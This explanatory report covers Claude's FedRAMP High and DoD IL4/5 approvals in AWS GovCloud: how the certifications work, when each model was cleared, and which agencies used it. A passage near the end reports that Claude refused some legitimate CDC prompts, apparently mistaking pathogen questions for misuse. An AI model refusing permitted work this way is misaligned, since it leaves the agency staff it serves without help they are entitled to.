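# Claude in AWS GovCloud: FedRAMP High and Defense Department authorizations

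## What FedRAMP High and the Defense Department's impact levels certify

Claude is a family of large language models from the AI company Anthropic. US government bodies have used it for sensitive unclassified work through Amazon Bedrock, a service that Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs in AWS GovCloud (US), its cloud regions for government data. Claude models became available in GovCloud in 2024 but were not themselves approved at FedRAMP High and the Defense Department's Impact Levels 4 and 5 until May 2025. AWS reported the approval that month in *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025), and Anthropic reported it on June 11 in *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025).

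FedRAMP High and the Defense Department's impact levels come from two different programs, and each applies to something narrower than Claude or Amazon as a whole. Anyone deciding whether a model may handle a particular file needs to know what they cover.

### FedRAMP and its three levels

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is meant to let agencies reuse one security review of a cloud product instead of each doing their own. At the end of 2022, Congress passed the law that now governs the program, and in July 2024 the White House budget office replaced the program's guidance, according to FedRAMP.

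An accredited outside firm tests the provider's system against a fixed list of safeguards and reports what it finds. Under the established form of review, known as Rev5, FedRAMP then confirms only that the resulting package is complete and has enough information for agencies to use. An official at each agency decides whether to run a system with that agency's data and, if so, grants an authority to operate (ATO). The rules that FedRAMP (2026) published in June require agencies to make this decision for every system that uses a certified cloud service. In *What's Changing in 2026*, FedRAMP complains of a widespread belief that its authorization meant the whole government had accepted the risk.

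Strictly speaking, Low, Moderate and High are grades for an agency's own system. FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Class* explains that the agency estimates the harm if the information leaked, if someone altered it, or if it became unavailable, and the worst of the three estimates sets the grade for the whole system. The federal standard FIPS 199, as quoted by the software vendor FileCloud, describes the harm as "limited" at Low, "serious" at Moderate and "severe or catastrophic" at High.

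FedRAMP set a baseline of controls, or individual safeguards, for each level, mostly from the National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalog. FedRAMP's *Rev. 5 Transition Overview* (2023) lists 410 controls for High, 323 for Moderate and 156 for Low. Some controls are also stricter at higher levels. *What are the 2024 DoD Cloud Computing Security Requirements* (2024), from the assessment firm Schellman, lists a limit of four hours at Moderate and one hour at High for the control on departing staff. FedRAMP's 2026 rules leave most such values to the provider, so these figures may change.

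### The Defense Department's impact levels

The Defense Department builds on FedRAMP's work and adds its own rules. Those rules used to be in a single Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide. Schellman reports that the department has since replaced it with two guides, one for cloud providers and one for the department's own customers. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) writes both. The old name is still in use, and AWS used it for the 2025 approvals.

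The impact level for a set of data depends largely on whether it contains controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect. The table follows the January 2025 edition of DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025).

| Impact Level | Data | Separation from other customers | Provider staff with access |
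|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public data, and less sensitive unclassified data that is not CUI | No Defense Department rule beyond FedRAMP's | Any nationality; Tier 1 background investigation |
| IL4 | CUI | Strong virtual separation; shared hardware allowed | US citizens, nationals or "US persons"; Tier 2 |
| IL5 | CUI that needs more protection; unclassified national security systems | Physical separation from customers outside the federal government | Same nationality rule; Tier 4 with access to customer data, Tier 2 without |
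| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | Dedicated infrastructure in facilities approved for classified work | US citizens only; Tier 3 or Tier 5 |

DISA uses the same phrase, a "serious adverse effect", for the harm from a leak at IL4, IL5 and IL6. CUI goes to IL5 instead of IL4 when the information's owner, or a law or regulation, calls for stronger protection. Data from an unclassified national security system, such as one that supports intelligence work or military command, has to go to IL5 in any case.

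The clearest difference between IL4 and IL5 is who may share hardware with the Defense Department. At IL4, a provider may keep the department's data on the same machines as a company's data if encryption or access rules prevent each customer from reaching the other's data and monitoring detects attempts to do so. At IL5, customers outside the federal government, including state and local agencies, must be on physically separate infrastructure, while other federal agencies may share hardware with virtual separation. The IL5 rule is not fully settled, because DISA marks the passage as under review and elsewhere in the same guide accepts logical separation from outside unclassified infrastructure at levels 2, 4 and 5.

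IL4 and IL5 both limit personnel to US persons, a category that includes lawful permanent residents. IL5 also requires a deeper background investigation for staff who can access customer data. This requirement is relaxed when administrators get only narrow, temporary access, in which case the supervisor needs a Tier 4 check and the subordinate needs a Tier 2 check. IL5 administrators must also log in with a hardware token or something equally strong. DISA prefers this at IL4 but accepts weaker methods.

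FedRAMP High and IL5 are separate designations, and DISA calls it inaccurate to attach an impact level number to FedRAMP at all. A product with FedRAMP High meets most of the requirements for IL4, but it still needs a readiness check and a review of the provider's clearance policy. IL5 requires the High baseline plus additional Defense Department controls. National security systems require about 178 more controls and settings, by Schellman's estimate, and most IL5 products do not have them. IL5 approval alone therefore does not show that a product meets the requirements for a national security system.

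### Region, service, model, agency

AWS opened GovCloud in 2011 as infrastructure designed to meet US government security rules, according to *Accelerating government innovation*. It now has two regions, US-West and US-East. *Amazon Bedrock achieves FedRAMP High authorization* (2024) describes Bedrock, one of the services in GovCloud, as a way for customers to call models from several companies through a single programming interface without running their own servers.

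Approval is granted in layers, starting with the cloud region. AWS's *Department of Defense Cloud Service Provider Security Requirements Guide* states that DISA has given GovCloud a provisional authorization at IL2, IL4 and IL5, and a separate AWS region, the Secret Region, one at IL6. "Provisional" means that the department has judged the offering fit to host its data before any particular customer has accepted the risk, not that the authorization is temporary. Each authorization applies to a named offering, not to the company that provides it. Software running on an authorized platform inherits the platform's safeguards, but DISA still requires a separate assessment of the software.

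The service, Bedrock, reached FedRAMP High in GovCloud US-West on August 1, 2024, and AWS still listed it as in scope for GovCloud on November 11, 2026.

Models are approved separately from Bedrock itself. AWS lists them in *Amazon Bedrock models*, with one column for FedRAMP Moderate in its ordinary US regions and another for FedRAMP High in GovCloud. In a copy from May 2026, not every Claude model had a mark in both. Claude's approval came almost ten months after Bedrock's, so in the autumn of 2024 Bedrock was FedRAMP High but Claude was not. Bedrock's add-on features also need checking, because AWS announced approval of its Agents, Guardrails, Knowledge Bases and Model Evaluation tools only when it announced approval of the first Claude models.

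The last layer is the agency's ATO, which covers a specific system with specific data. In the Defense Department, an ATO from one component's official is valid only within that component unless DISA authorizes wider use. Approvals at the lower layers do not oblige anyone to use a product, as the Defense Department showed when it excluded Claude in 2026.

### Who answers for what

AWS is responsible for securing the buildings, hardware and storage media, and a customer who builds on GovCloud inherits those controls without having to document them again. Of the remaining controls, some are shared between AWS and the customer, and others are the customer's alone. The customer still has to write a security plan for its own application, put it through review and get the ATO.

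Under DISA's companion guide for the department's customers, *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), the customer chooses the impact level and must keep contractors from putting CUI into an IL2 environment. The customer should encrypt stored data with keys that it alone controls, partly because it can then destroy the data by destroying the keys, without the provider's help. Where such encryption is impossible, the customer's authorizing official has to accept the added risk. The provider may not mine or reuse Defense Department data for anything outside the contract.

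AWS says that the settings of a Bedrock model evaluation job, including storage names and tags, must not contain export-controlled information. Certification does not stop users from entering it, so customers have to enforce this rule themselves. AWS also says that some descriptive data about customized models can leave GovCloud when a customer asks it to investigate a fault.

None of these reviews tests whether Claude's answers are right. They concern the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, where "integrity" means that nobody has improperly altered or destroyed the data, not that it is true. A model could invent a regulation inside a GovCloud system with all 410 controls in place, and the system would still comply. Neither FedRAMP High nor IL5 includes a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests or acts safely when it can operate other software. Bedrock offers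 tools for evaluating and restricting models, but their approval means that an agency may run them on sensitive data and is not evidence that anyone has done so.

### From "High" to "Class D"

AWS now uses the term "FedRAMP Class D certification" in its GovCloud documentation, while its older announcements used "FedRAMP High". The new terms come from FedRAMP's Consolidated Rules for 2026, which the program launched in June with *Propelling Change* (2026) and which took effect on July 4. The rules replaced "authorization" with "certification" so that people would stop confusing FedRAMP's approval with an agency's authorization to operate (ATO), and they replaced the levels with Classes A to D.

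For a Rev5 certification, Class D corresponds to the old High. FedRAMP lists the two side by side in its table of marketplace designations, and AWS labels the relevant column "Class D (formerly High baseline)". When FedRAMP proposed the renaming, it planned to convert existing authorizations automatically, so the new label does not by itself mean that a service was reviewed again.

High refers to the harm that would result if an agency's system failed, while a class refers to how much evidence a provider has agreed to supply about its service. FedRAMP stresses that a class does not measure how secure the service is. Agencies still rate their own systems as Low, Moderate or High, and may use a Class C service in some High systems if they add safeguards to compensate. FedRAMP's pages are not quite consistent about how the classes relate to these levels. A July 30 notice from FedRAMP (2026)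 describes Class C as replacing the Moderate level, while its guidance to agencies warns against treating classes as one-for-one replacements.

FedRAMP is moving to a new review process called 20x, in which providers continually validate their security instead of passing an assessment at one point in time. In its July notice, FedRAMP planned to pilot a 20x Class D in late 2026 and offer it formally in early 2027. It intends this version to be "significantly more robust" than the Rev5 one. New Rev5 certifications end on June 11, 2027, and existing ones stay active until at least the end of 2028. For a while, "Class D" will therefore refer to two unequal certifications, and buyers will have to ask which one a provider holds.

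### Three data sets, sorted

Suppose a Defense Department office wants to use a model on a public web page, an employee's personnel file and a report classified Secret.

The web page belongs at IL2, which covers all data cleared for public release. Its contents don't need to be kept confidential, though the office may still want to protect it from tampering.

The personnel file is unclassified, but privacy law requires the office to protect it, so it is CUI and needs at least IL4. DISA warns that some CUI needs a further assessment before it can go into an IL4 service, and gives privacy as an example. FedRAMP's baselines do not include the additional privacy controls, which FedRAMP deliberately left for agencies to apply according to their data. The office might also decide that the file needs IL5. GovCloud can host the file at either level if the particular model has the matching approval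 and the office's system has its ATO.

The Secret report requires IL6, and GovCloud is authorized only up to IL5. Neither FedRAMP High nor Class D covers classified information. The report would have to go to an IL6 environment such as the AWS Secret Region, and only to a model cleared for use there. Pasting even one classified paragraph into a prompt in GovCloud would cause what DISA calls a data spill, a security incident that requires an immediate response from both the office and the cloud provider.

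## Which Claude models were cleared in GovCloud, and when

AWS announced the first approvals of Claude models in May 2025. It has added newer models since then but announced most of them only as available. In the table, "available" means a GovCloud customer could call the model, and "approved" means AWS listed that version at FedRAMP High and Impact Levels 4 and 5.

| Date | Event | Result for Claude in GovCloud |
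|---|---|---|
| December 21, 2023 | AWS opens Bedrock in GovCloud US-West | None announced |
| June 26, 2024 | Anthropic announces Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet in GovCloud and in the AWS Marketplace for the intelligence community | Available |
| August 1, 2024 | Bedrock receives FedRAMP High in US-West | Service authorization only |
| October 31, 2024 | AWS opens Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku to Bedrock customers in US-West | Available |
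| May 23, 2025 | AWS lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1 and Claude 3 Haiku, with Meta's Llama 3 8B and 70B, at FedRAMP High and IL4/5 | Approved |
| June 11, 2025 | Anthropic and AWS publicize the May approval | No change |
| November 10, 2025 | AWS adds Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both regions | Available |
| Late June 2026 | AWS adds Claude Opus 4.8 | Available |
| June 25, 2026 | AWS announces approval of OpenAI and NVIDIA models | No change |
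| July 2026 | AWS adds Claude Sonnet 5 | Available |
| Early August 2026 | AWS adds Claude Opus 5 | Available |
| September 1, 2026 | AWS adds Claude Fable 5.1 | Available |

### Why the approval is easy to misdate

Each of the 2024 announcements is accurate, but together they wrongly suggest that Claude had FedRAMP High that year. AWS (2023) opened Bedrock in GovCloud US-West in December 2023. In June 2024 Anthropic announced Claude in GovCloud and described the AWS marketplaces as meeting "stringent government security standards". Five weeks later Bedrock received FedRAMP High, and AWS told agencies with High requirements that they could now use it to access large language models. By the end of October, Claude was among those models. A later reader who sees that an authorized service offered Claude could easily assume that the authorization covered Claude too.

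But AWS had not yet announced approval of any Claude model. Its August notice did not specify any models or an impact level. In October, AWS's *Anthropic’s Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku models are now available* (2024) said customers could use the two models but did not mention FedRAMP. The approval came on May 23, 2025.

Dating the authorizations to June 2025 is a smaller error, because the models' status had not changed since May. On June 11, during its annual Washington summit, AWS published a blog post with almost the same title as its May notice, and Anthropic published its own announcement. FedScoop's *Claude, Llama can now be used with highly sensitive data* then reported that Amazon had announced the authorizations that Wednesday.

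The phrase "approved model" can also mislead. Anthropic's help pages explain that FedRAMP and the impact levels certify cloud services, and that a model is a software component running inside one. Yet Anthropic's *Claude for government* tells customers that AWS "authorizes each model separately" in GovCloud. The two statements are compatible if the approval covers the way Bedrock runs a particular model. A footnote in AWS's list of certified services supports this reading. For models that Bedrock hosts itself, the certification includes secure transmission, the execution environment, access controls, encryption and monitoring. A customer who calls the same Claude model through Anthropic's own API is therefore using a service with no FedRAMP authorization.

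### Two questions the announcements leave open

Anthropic said in June 2024 that Claude 3 Haiku was available in GovCloud, but AWS wrote in October that Bedrock customers in US-West could use it "beginning today". Anthropic may have meant a marketplace listing or limited access, with general access through Bedrock following in October. This fits Anthropic's June announcement, which did not mention Bedrock and referred to making its models available in "the AWS marketplaces". Alternatively, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have been new in October, and AWS may have worded its notice loosely. Neither company has explained the discrepancy.

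Anthropic listed Claude 3 Sonnet in June 2024, but AWS left it out of both the October notice and the May 2025 approval, and it was not on AWS's model status list in May 2026. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a different model, so its later approval does not extend to Claude 3 Sonnet. October 31, 2024 is the safer date for when Claude became usable through Bedrock in GovCloud, because it comes from AWS, which runs the service.

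The date Bedrock itself gained IL4 and IL5 is also unclear. AWS's *DoD CC SRG*, a table of services in scope for Defense Department work, now lists Bedrock at both levels in GovCloud and at IL6 in the Secret Region, but gives no dates. The latest plausible date is May 23, 2025, since AWS described the models as approved at IL4 and IL5 "within Amazon Bedrock". In AWS's June blog post, Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, credited "Amazon Bedrock's FedRAMP High and DoD IL4/5 authorization" for Claude's new uses. That could mean the service and the models reached those levels together, but a quotation in a promotional post is weak evidence.

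### What the May 2025 approval included

The two Claude models were not Anthropic's strongest at the time. In April 2025 Anthropic was calling Claude 3.7 Sonnet its most intelligent model, and in June it mentioned 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models only as possible later additions. The May notice included Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1 but not v2, which has its own entry on AWS's status list.

AWS announced approval of four Bedrock features along with the models:

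- Agents lets a model carry out a task in several steps, using an agency's other systems along the way.
- Knowledge Bases connects a model to an agency's own documents. Bedrock retrieves relevant passages and gives them to the model with the user's question.
- Guardrails applies limits that the agency sets, such as blocking certain topics or removing personal information.
- Model Evaluation helps an agency compare models and choose one for a given job.

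Knowledge Bases and Agents expand what an agency can build the most. With a model alone, staff can paste in a document and ask for a summary. Knowledge Bases lets them ask questions about a whole archive, and Agents lets the model act on what it finds. Their approval matters because both features also handle the agency's data directly.

### Newer models, available and approved

In November 2025, AWS made Claude Sonnet 4.5 available in GovCloud's US-West and US-East regions through cross-region inference, which lets Bedrock process a request in either region (AWS, 2025). The notice was about access, and it is harder to establish whether Sonnet 4.5 also has approval.

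In May 2026, AWS's status list included nine Claude models, among them Sonnet 4.5, with 13 marks across its Moderate and High columns. At most nine of those marks can be in the Moderate column, so at least four must be in the High column. The May 2025 notice accounts for two of those four, so at least two more Claude models had reached FedRAMP High by May 2026, though the count doesn't show which.

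In June 2026, AWS (2026) announced FedRAMP High and IL4/5 authorization for Kiro, its AI coding tool, which already offered Sonnet 4.5 to developers in GovCloud US-West. This suggests that Sonnet 4.5 may be cleared too, but it doesn't prove that AWS has approved the model for direct use in Bedrock. A buyer should check the live status list, which now covers IL4 and IL5 as well as FedRAMP, according to AWS's GovCloud guide.

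The gap between availability and approval has varied by model. AWS's *OpenAI GPT OSS and NVIDIA Nemotron Models Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced two families of downloadable models in GovCloud in April. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 became generally available in GovCloud's US-West region on June 3 (AWS, 2026). AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced approval for all of them on June 25, 22 days after GPT-5.4 became available and about two months after the downloadable models did. The gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost seven months.

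AWS's newsletter for the second half of June listed the approved models as GPT-5.4, the 20B and 120B sizes of GPT-OSS, and four Nemotron models. It listed Claude Opus 4.8 as "now available", separately from the "newly authorized models". Customers who saw them all under one headline could easily have assumed Opus 4.8 was approved too.

Turning on Opus 4.8 takes several administrative steps, which are separate from security approval. According to AWS (2026), an administrator first accepts the license terms in a linked commercial AWS account, because they can't be accepted in GovCloud. A GovCloud administrator then enables the model in US-West. Applications must call it through a cross-region profile and have permissions for the model in both GovCloud regions. An office whose ATO covers only US-West should therefore ask whether its data may also go to US-East.

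AWS has kept adding Claude models. AWSInsider's *Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 Becomes Available in AWS GovCloud* (2026) reported in July that customers in both regions could use Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. In the first half of August, AWS (2026) listed Opus 5 as available in both regions, and on September 1, AWS (2026) announced Fable 5.1 as "generally available". The late October newsletter from AWS (2026) listed a new feature for Claude models but no Claude approval. AWS could still have recorded an approval only on the status list.

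AWS's marketing does not always make the distinction clear. In a 2026 blog post on model choice in GovCloud, AWS advertised compliance as "inherited, not rebuilt" and listed FedRAMP Class D and IL4/5 among the requirements met. Further down, it referred readers to its documentation for which models are authorized at each level.

### How Google's Vertex AI compared

Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud's Vertex AI* (2025) announced on April 2, 2025 that Claude had authorization for FedRAMP High and IL2 work on Vertex AI, Google's service for calling AI models, seven weeks before the approval on Amazon Bedrock. In June, AWS described itself as the first cloud provider with FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 for Claude. The claim depended on IL4 and IL5, because Google already offered Claude at FedRAMP High.

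For a civilian agency in the spring of 2025, Vertex AI was arguably a better offer than Bedrock in GovCloud, which had approval for only two older Claude models. Vertex AI customers could use the complete Claude family, including 3.7 Sonnet, once they set up Google's Assured Workloads, a set of extra controls for government work.

A Defense Department office with controlled unclassified information (CUI) could not choose Vertex AI, because IL2 excludes CUI. In April 2025, Anthropic called IL5 on Vertex AI a future goal. That June, it listed Vertex AI at FedRAMP High and IL2, and Bedrock at FedRAMP Moderate and High, IL2, IL4 and IL5. As of November 2026, Anthropic still told customers that Vertex AI was not an IL5 environment, and it directed those with data under US arms export rules to Bedrock in GovCloud.

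### One office at two dates

Suppose a Defense Department office with an account in GovCloud US-West wants to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1 to summarize contract files that contain CUI. It first asks in December 2024.

The region is suitable because AWS already had IL5 authorization for GovCloud. Bedrock had FedRAMP High, but its suitability is less certain because the office would have to ask AWS or DISA for proof of IL4 or IL5.

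The plan fails because the model had not been approved. AWS had offered Claude 3.5 Sonnet in US-West since October 31, so the office's developers could use it, and the software might not have warned them that approval was missing. An official considering an ATO would have had no model approval to rely on. The office should not have given the model the contract files, though it could still have built a prototype with invented ones.

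By mid-June 2025, the region is still suitable, and AWS now lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1 at IL4 and IL5 within Bedrock, which covers both the service and the model. AWS has also announced approval of Knowledge Bases, if the office wants to use it to search the files. The developers have to stay on v1 because the notice does not include v2. They should also stay in US-West unless AWS confirms that the model runs in US-East, because the October announcement opened it only in US-West.

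The office still needs its authorization to operate (ATO), and AWS promised a "streamlined" process for getting it. If the files belong to an unclassified national security system, IL5 approval alone is not enough. If they are ordinary controlled unclassified information (CUI), the office can load the contract files once its authorizing official has signed the ATO.

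## Which agencies used Claude, and what the clearances led to

An agency with an approved model and its own authorization to operate (ATO) still had to follow Anthropic's Usage Policy, the contract terms on how customers may use Claude. The general policy was an early obstacle for intelligence agencies because it did not allow even lawful analysis of foreign intelligence.

### What Anthropic's terms allowed

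When Anthropic announced Claude in GovCloud in June 2024, it also announced contractual exceptions that let "carefully selected government agencies" use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. Its examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activity early enough for diplomacy to prevent it. Anthropic kept its bans on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. Because Anthropic selected the agencies, a GovCloud account alone did not entitle an agency to the exceptions.

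The exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), a grade in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which bases a model's safeguards on how dangerous its abilities are. A model stayed at ASL-2 if Anthropic judged that it did not substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse and could not act autonomously even at a low level. ASL-2 is unrelated to the Defense Department's IL2.

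Anthropic later loosened its terms for defense work. By January 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the policy for companies supplying Claude to the Defense Department also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court found that Anthropic could not enforce these prohibitions by technical means and could not directly see how the department used Claude.

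### The routes to Claude

GovCloud was one of several ways for an agency to get Claude, and it was not the route to classified work.

| Route | When | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock in GovCloud | Available October 2024, approved May 2025 | Unclassified, up to IL5 |
| Palantir's platform on AWS | November 2024 | Up to Secret (IL6) |
| Bedrock in Amazon's Top Secret cloud | Late 2024 | Up to Top Secret |
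| Claude Gov, through partners' platforms | In Defense Department use since March 2025 | Classified |
| Claude for Government, an application | 2025 | Unclassified, FedRAMP High |

Palantir is a data analytics company with many defense and intelligence customers. On November 7, 2024, Palantir, Anthropic and AWS announced that US intelligence and defense agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's platform, in an environment accredited at IL6. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the government, credits such partnerships with bringing Claude into the classified systems of the Defense Department and other agencies.

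McMiler reported in *Access Opens to Amazon Bedrock ML Platform on AWS Top Secret Cloud* that Bedrock then became available in Amazon's Top Secret cloud, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet among its models. The model was therefore available for Top Secret work months before AWS announced its approval for controlled unclassified information (CUI) in GovCloud. A model does not have to be approved for lower levels before it can be offered at higher ones.

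Claude Gov is a set of models that Anthropic built for national security customers. Anthropic announced it publicly on June 5, 2025, saying that agencies had already deployed the models and that access was limited to people working in classified environments, according to IC News' *Anthropic launches Claude Gov models for national security*. Anthropic says the models handle classified material, important foreign languages and cybersecurity data better than its general models, and refuse fewer legitimate requests. They are also monitored less than the commercial version of Claude, which has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the equivalent safeguard on Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see.

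Claude for Government, despite its similar name, is a separate application for unclassified work. Anthropic offered it through FedStart, a Palantir program that lets other companies run software in an environment for which Palantir already has FedRAMP authorization. FedScoop's *Palantir, Anthropic, Google deepen ties on government AI use with Claude partnership* reported that the program would let Anthropic offer Claude at FedRAMP High and IL5. In November 2026 Anthropic listed the application at FedRAMP High but not IL5, so the original announcement is not a reliable guide for Defense Department offices that handle CUI.

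The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole government, made Claude easier to buy. On August 5, 2025, GSA added Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of pre-negotiated contracts. A week later, GSA (2025) announced a "OneGov" deal that offered Claude to agencies in all three branches of government for $1 each for up to a year. The court order calls this a deal for Claude Gov, but GSA's announcement lists Claude for Government and Claude for Enterprise.

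Neither step was a security approval. The $1 deal combined a product for FedRAMP High work with an enterprise product that Anthropic still lists as having no FedRAMP authorization. An agency that bought both had to make sure its staff put sensitive data only into the FedRAMP High product. GSA terminated the deal after the president's ban on Claude in February 2026, but it was in force again by July, when FedScoop reported that it would expire in August.

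### Which agencies used it

The best-documented user of Claude in GovCloud is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). On June 2, 2025, it launched Elsa, an assistant that summarizes reports of drug side effects, compares labels and writes code. The FDA described Elsa's environment as a "high-security GovCloud environment" but did not name the model. Axios' *FDA launches agencywide AI tool* (2025) identified the environment as Amazon's. The model was Claude, according to *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini* (Chew and Yang, 2026), an article for companies that run clinical trials. The court order is consistent with this, because it mentions an Anthropic partner that replaced Claude with a competitor's model on an FDA contract.

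The FDA launched Elsa ten days after AWS announced Claude's approval, but the approval may not have led to the launch, because the FDA had already run a pilot with its scientific reviewers. It is not clear which model or cloud the pilot used. If it used Claude in GovCloud, the FDA was probably testing the model before AWS had announced any approval.

The U.S. Census Bureau had at least prepared to use Claude in GovCloud. Its technical notes, *Amazon Bedrock*, dated June 20, 2025, explain how to turn on Claude 3 Haiku and the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in US-West, the two Claude models that AWS had announced as approved. The notes include the access request form, but the space for describing the bureau's use cases is blank, so they don't show whether the bureau used Claude.

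The evidence for most other agencies comes from the court order and FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*, which drew on agencies' published inventories of AI projects and their replies to reporters. In the table, "cutoff only" means the main evidence is a step the agency took against Claude in 2026.

| Agency | What is known | Route | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Used Claude Gov from March 2025 | Partners' platforms | Use, route known |
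| FDA | Ran the Elsa assistant on Claude | GovCloud | Use, route known |
| Veterans Affairs (VA) | Reviewed possible cyber incidents with a tool from Andesite AI | Bedrock, region not stated | Use, route partly known |
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | Gave staff enterprise access | GSA's $1 deal | Use, route known |
| State | Had Claude among the models in StateChat, which thousands of staff use | Probably Palantir | Use, from an anonymous source |
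| Treasury | About 100 engineers wrote code with Anthropic products | Not stated | Use, route unknown |
| NASA | Piloted a chatbot at Goddard and planned one at Langley for CUI | Not stated | Pilot and plan |
| Office of Personnel Management | Tested Claude for summaries and drafting | Not stated | Early trial |
| Commerce | Its trade agency planned to automate research reports | Not stated | Plan, then "no longer uses Claude" |
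| Energy | Its nuclear security agency paused work involving Claude and sent Anthropic stop-work orders | Not stated | Cutoff, but use very likely |
| Federal Housing Finance Agency | Announced it was "terminating all use" | Not stated | Cutoff only |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Told staff to remove Claude from a website | Not stated | Cutoff only |
| Homeland Security | Ordered firewall blocks on Anthropic's tools | Not stated | Cutoff, with some indication of use in its inventory |
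| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused a request to authorize a Claude model | None | Cutoff only |

A cutoff does not prove that an agency had used Claude. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, someone had asked for permission to use it, and the commission said no. A firewall block is also weak evidence, since it can keep employees off a public website that their agency never paid for. The list of defendants in Anthropic's lawsuit is not a list of customers either. The company conceded that it had no evidence that four of them, including the Social Security Administration and the Federal Reserve Board, had taken part in carrying out the ban.

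The public record also omits some users. About half of the 20 agency inventories FedScoop reviewed mentioned Claude or Anthropic, a count FedScoop called "almost certainly an undercount". The inventories exclude the Defense Department, national security uses and most research, and some list only a contractor or cloud provider. Treasury's inventory did not mention Claude, though about 100 of the department's engineers were using Anthropic's products.

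This makes it hard to tell how much Claude was used in GovCloud. VA's tool could have run there or in Amazon's ordinary US regions, where Bedrock has FedRAMP Moderate. NASA's Langley chatbot may have been planned for GovCloud, since it was meant for controlled unclassified information (CUI) and was going to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models approved there. But Claude was also available at FedRAMP High on Google's Vertex AI, and the inventory entry, as FedScoop describes it, does not show which cloud NASA chose.

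### When an approved tool does not do the job

In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said this happened because the CDC was using the general commercial model instead of one adapted for government. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and the court saw no sign that the CDC thought the refusals were malicious or was unhappy with the solution.

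The order does not describe the prompts. But a disease agency has to ask about dangerous pathogens, and a model trained to refuse help with biological weapons could easily misclassify some of those questions as misuse.

Security reviews do not test for refusals like these, and moving to GovCloud might not have prevented them. Anthropic offers its Gov models in Bedrock only for classified work, so an agency handling controlled unclassified information there gets the general models. An agency would be sensible to try Claude on a sample of its own difficult questions before building anything around it, and to agree with Anthropic in advance on what happens if Claude refuses to answer them.

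Chew and Yang report that FDA staff criticized Elsa for inconsistent answers and for hallucinations, meaning false statements presented as fact. But some staff valued Claude highly, and one told NOTUS that for serious scientific work "there is no substitute" for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These accounts may concern different tools, since HHS staff also had direct access to Claude, and neither is a measurement of accuracy.

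### Did the approvals open up defense work?

Anthropic said in June 2025 that the approvals were "opening new possibilities" in defense and intelligence. That was true for Defense Department work with controlled unclassified information on AWS, since AWS had not announced approval of Claude for such work before May 2025.

AI companies generally need their own FedRAMP authorization, or a partner with an authorized cloud, before they can sell to agencies. Jessica Salmoiraghi of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, described FedRAMP to FedScoop as "a license to participate".

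On July 14, 2025, about seven weeks after the approval, the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced agreements with leading AI companies. Anthropic's two-year agreement was its first directly with that office. It allowed the department to spend up to $200 million but did not commit it to spending that much. An agreement of that size may well have taken more than seven weeks to arrange, so talks may have begun before the approval, and the timing alone doesn't show that the approval led to the agreement.

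Anthropic's defense work had begun by then. Intelligence and defense agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and the Defense Department had used Claude Gov since March 2025. After 18 months of vetting by the department's counterintelligence and security agency, Anthropic also obtained a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a company to support classified projects. Neither the agencies' use of Claude nor the clearance depended on Claude's approval in GovCloud.

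The other companies' agreements make the GovCloud approval look less important still. Google, OpenAI and xAI received similar ones with the same $200 million ceiling, according to Anthropic, and their clearances were uneven:

- Google was well placed. Google Cloud had announced FedRAMP High for the service that hosts its Gemini models in March 2025, and its infrastructure was accredited at IL5. That accreditation does not establish that Gemini itself was approved at IL5.
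- OpenAI was still seeking its own FedRAMP authorization in August 2025, as was Anthropic, and FedScoop reported that both relied on partners' clouds in the meantime. OpenAI therefore had a way to reach agencies, but its own products had not been through the program.
- Whether xAI's Grok had any relevant clearance by July 2025 is unclear.

AWS announced the same approval for Meta's Llama models as for Claude, but Meta was not one of the four companies that won agreements. The approval alone was not enough to win an agreement, and there is little sign that it decided who got one.

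The IL4 or IL5 approval may have mattered more for later work. The agreement began with identifying possible uses and was supposed to lead to a prototype. Identifying uses does not necessarily require CUI, but a working system for ordinary defense offices probably would, which would make the approval hard to do without.

Claude's main advantage in the Defense Department was on classified systems. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Claude had until recently been the only AI model authorized on them. Anthropic gained that position through Palantir and Claude Gov, and would probably have had it even without the GovCloud approval.

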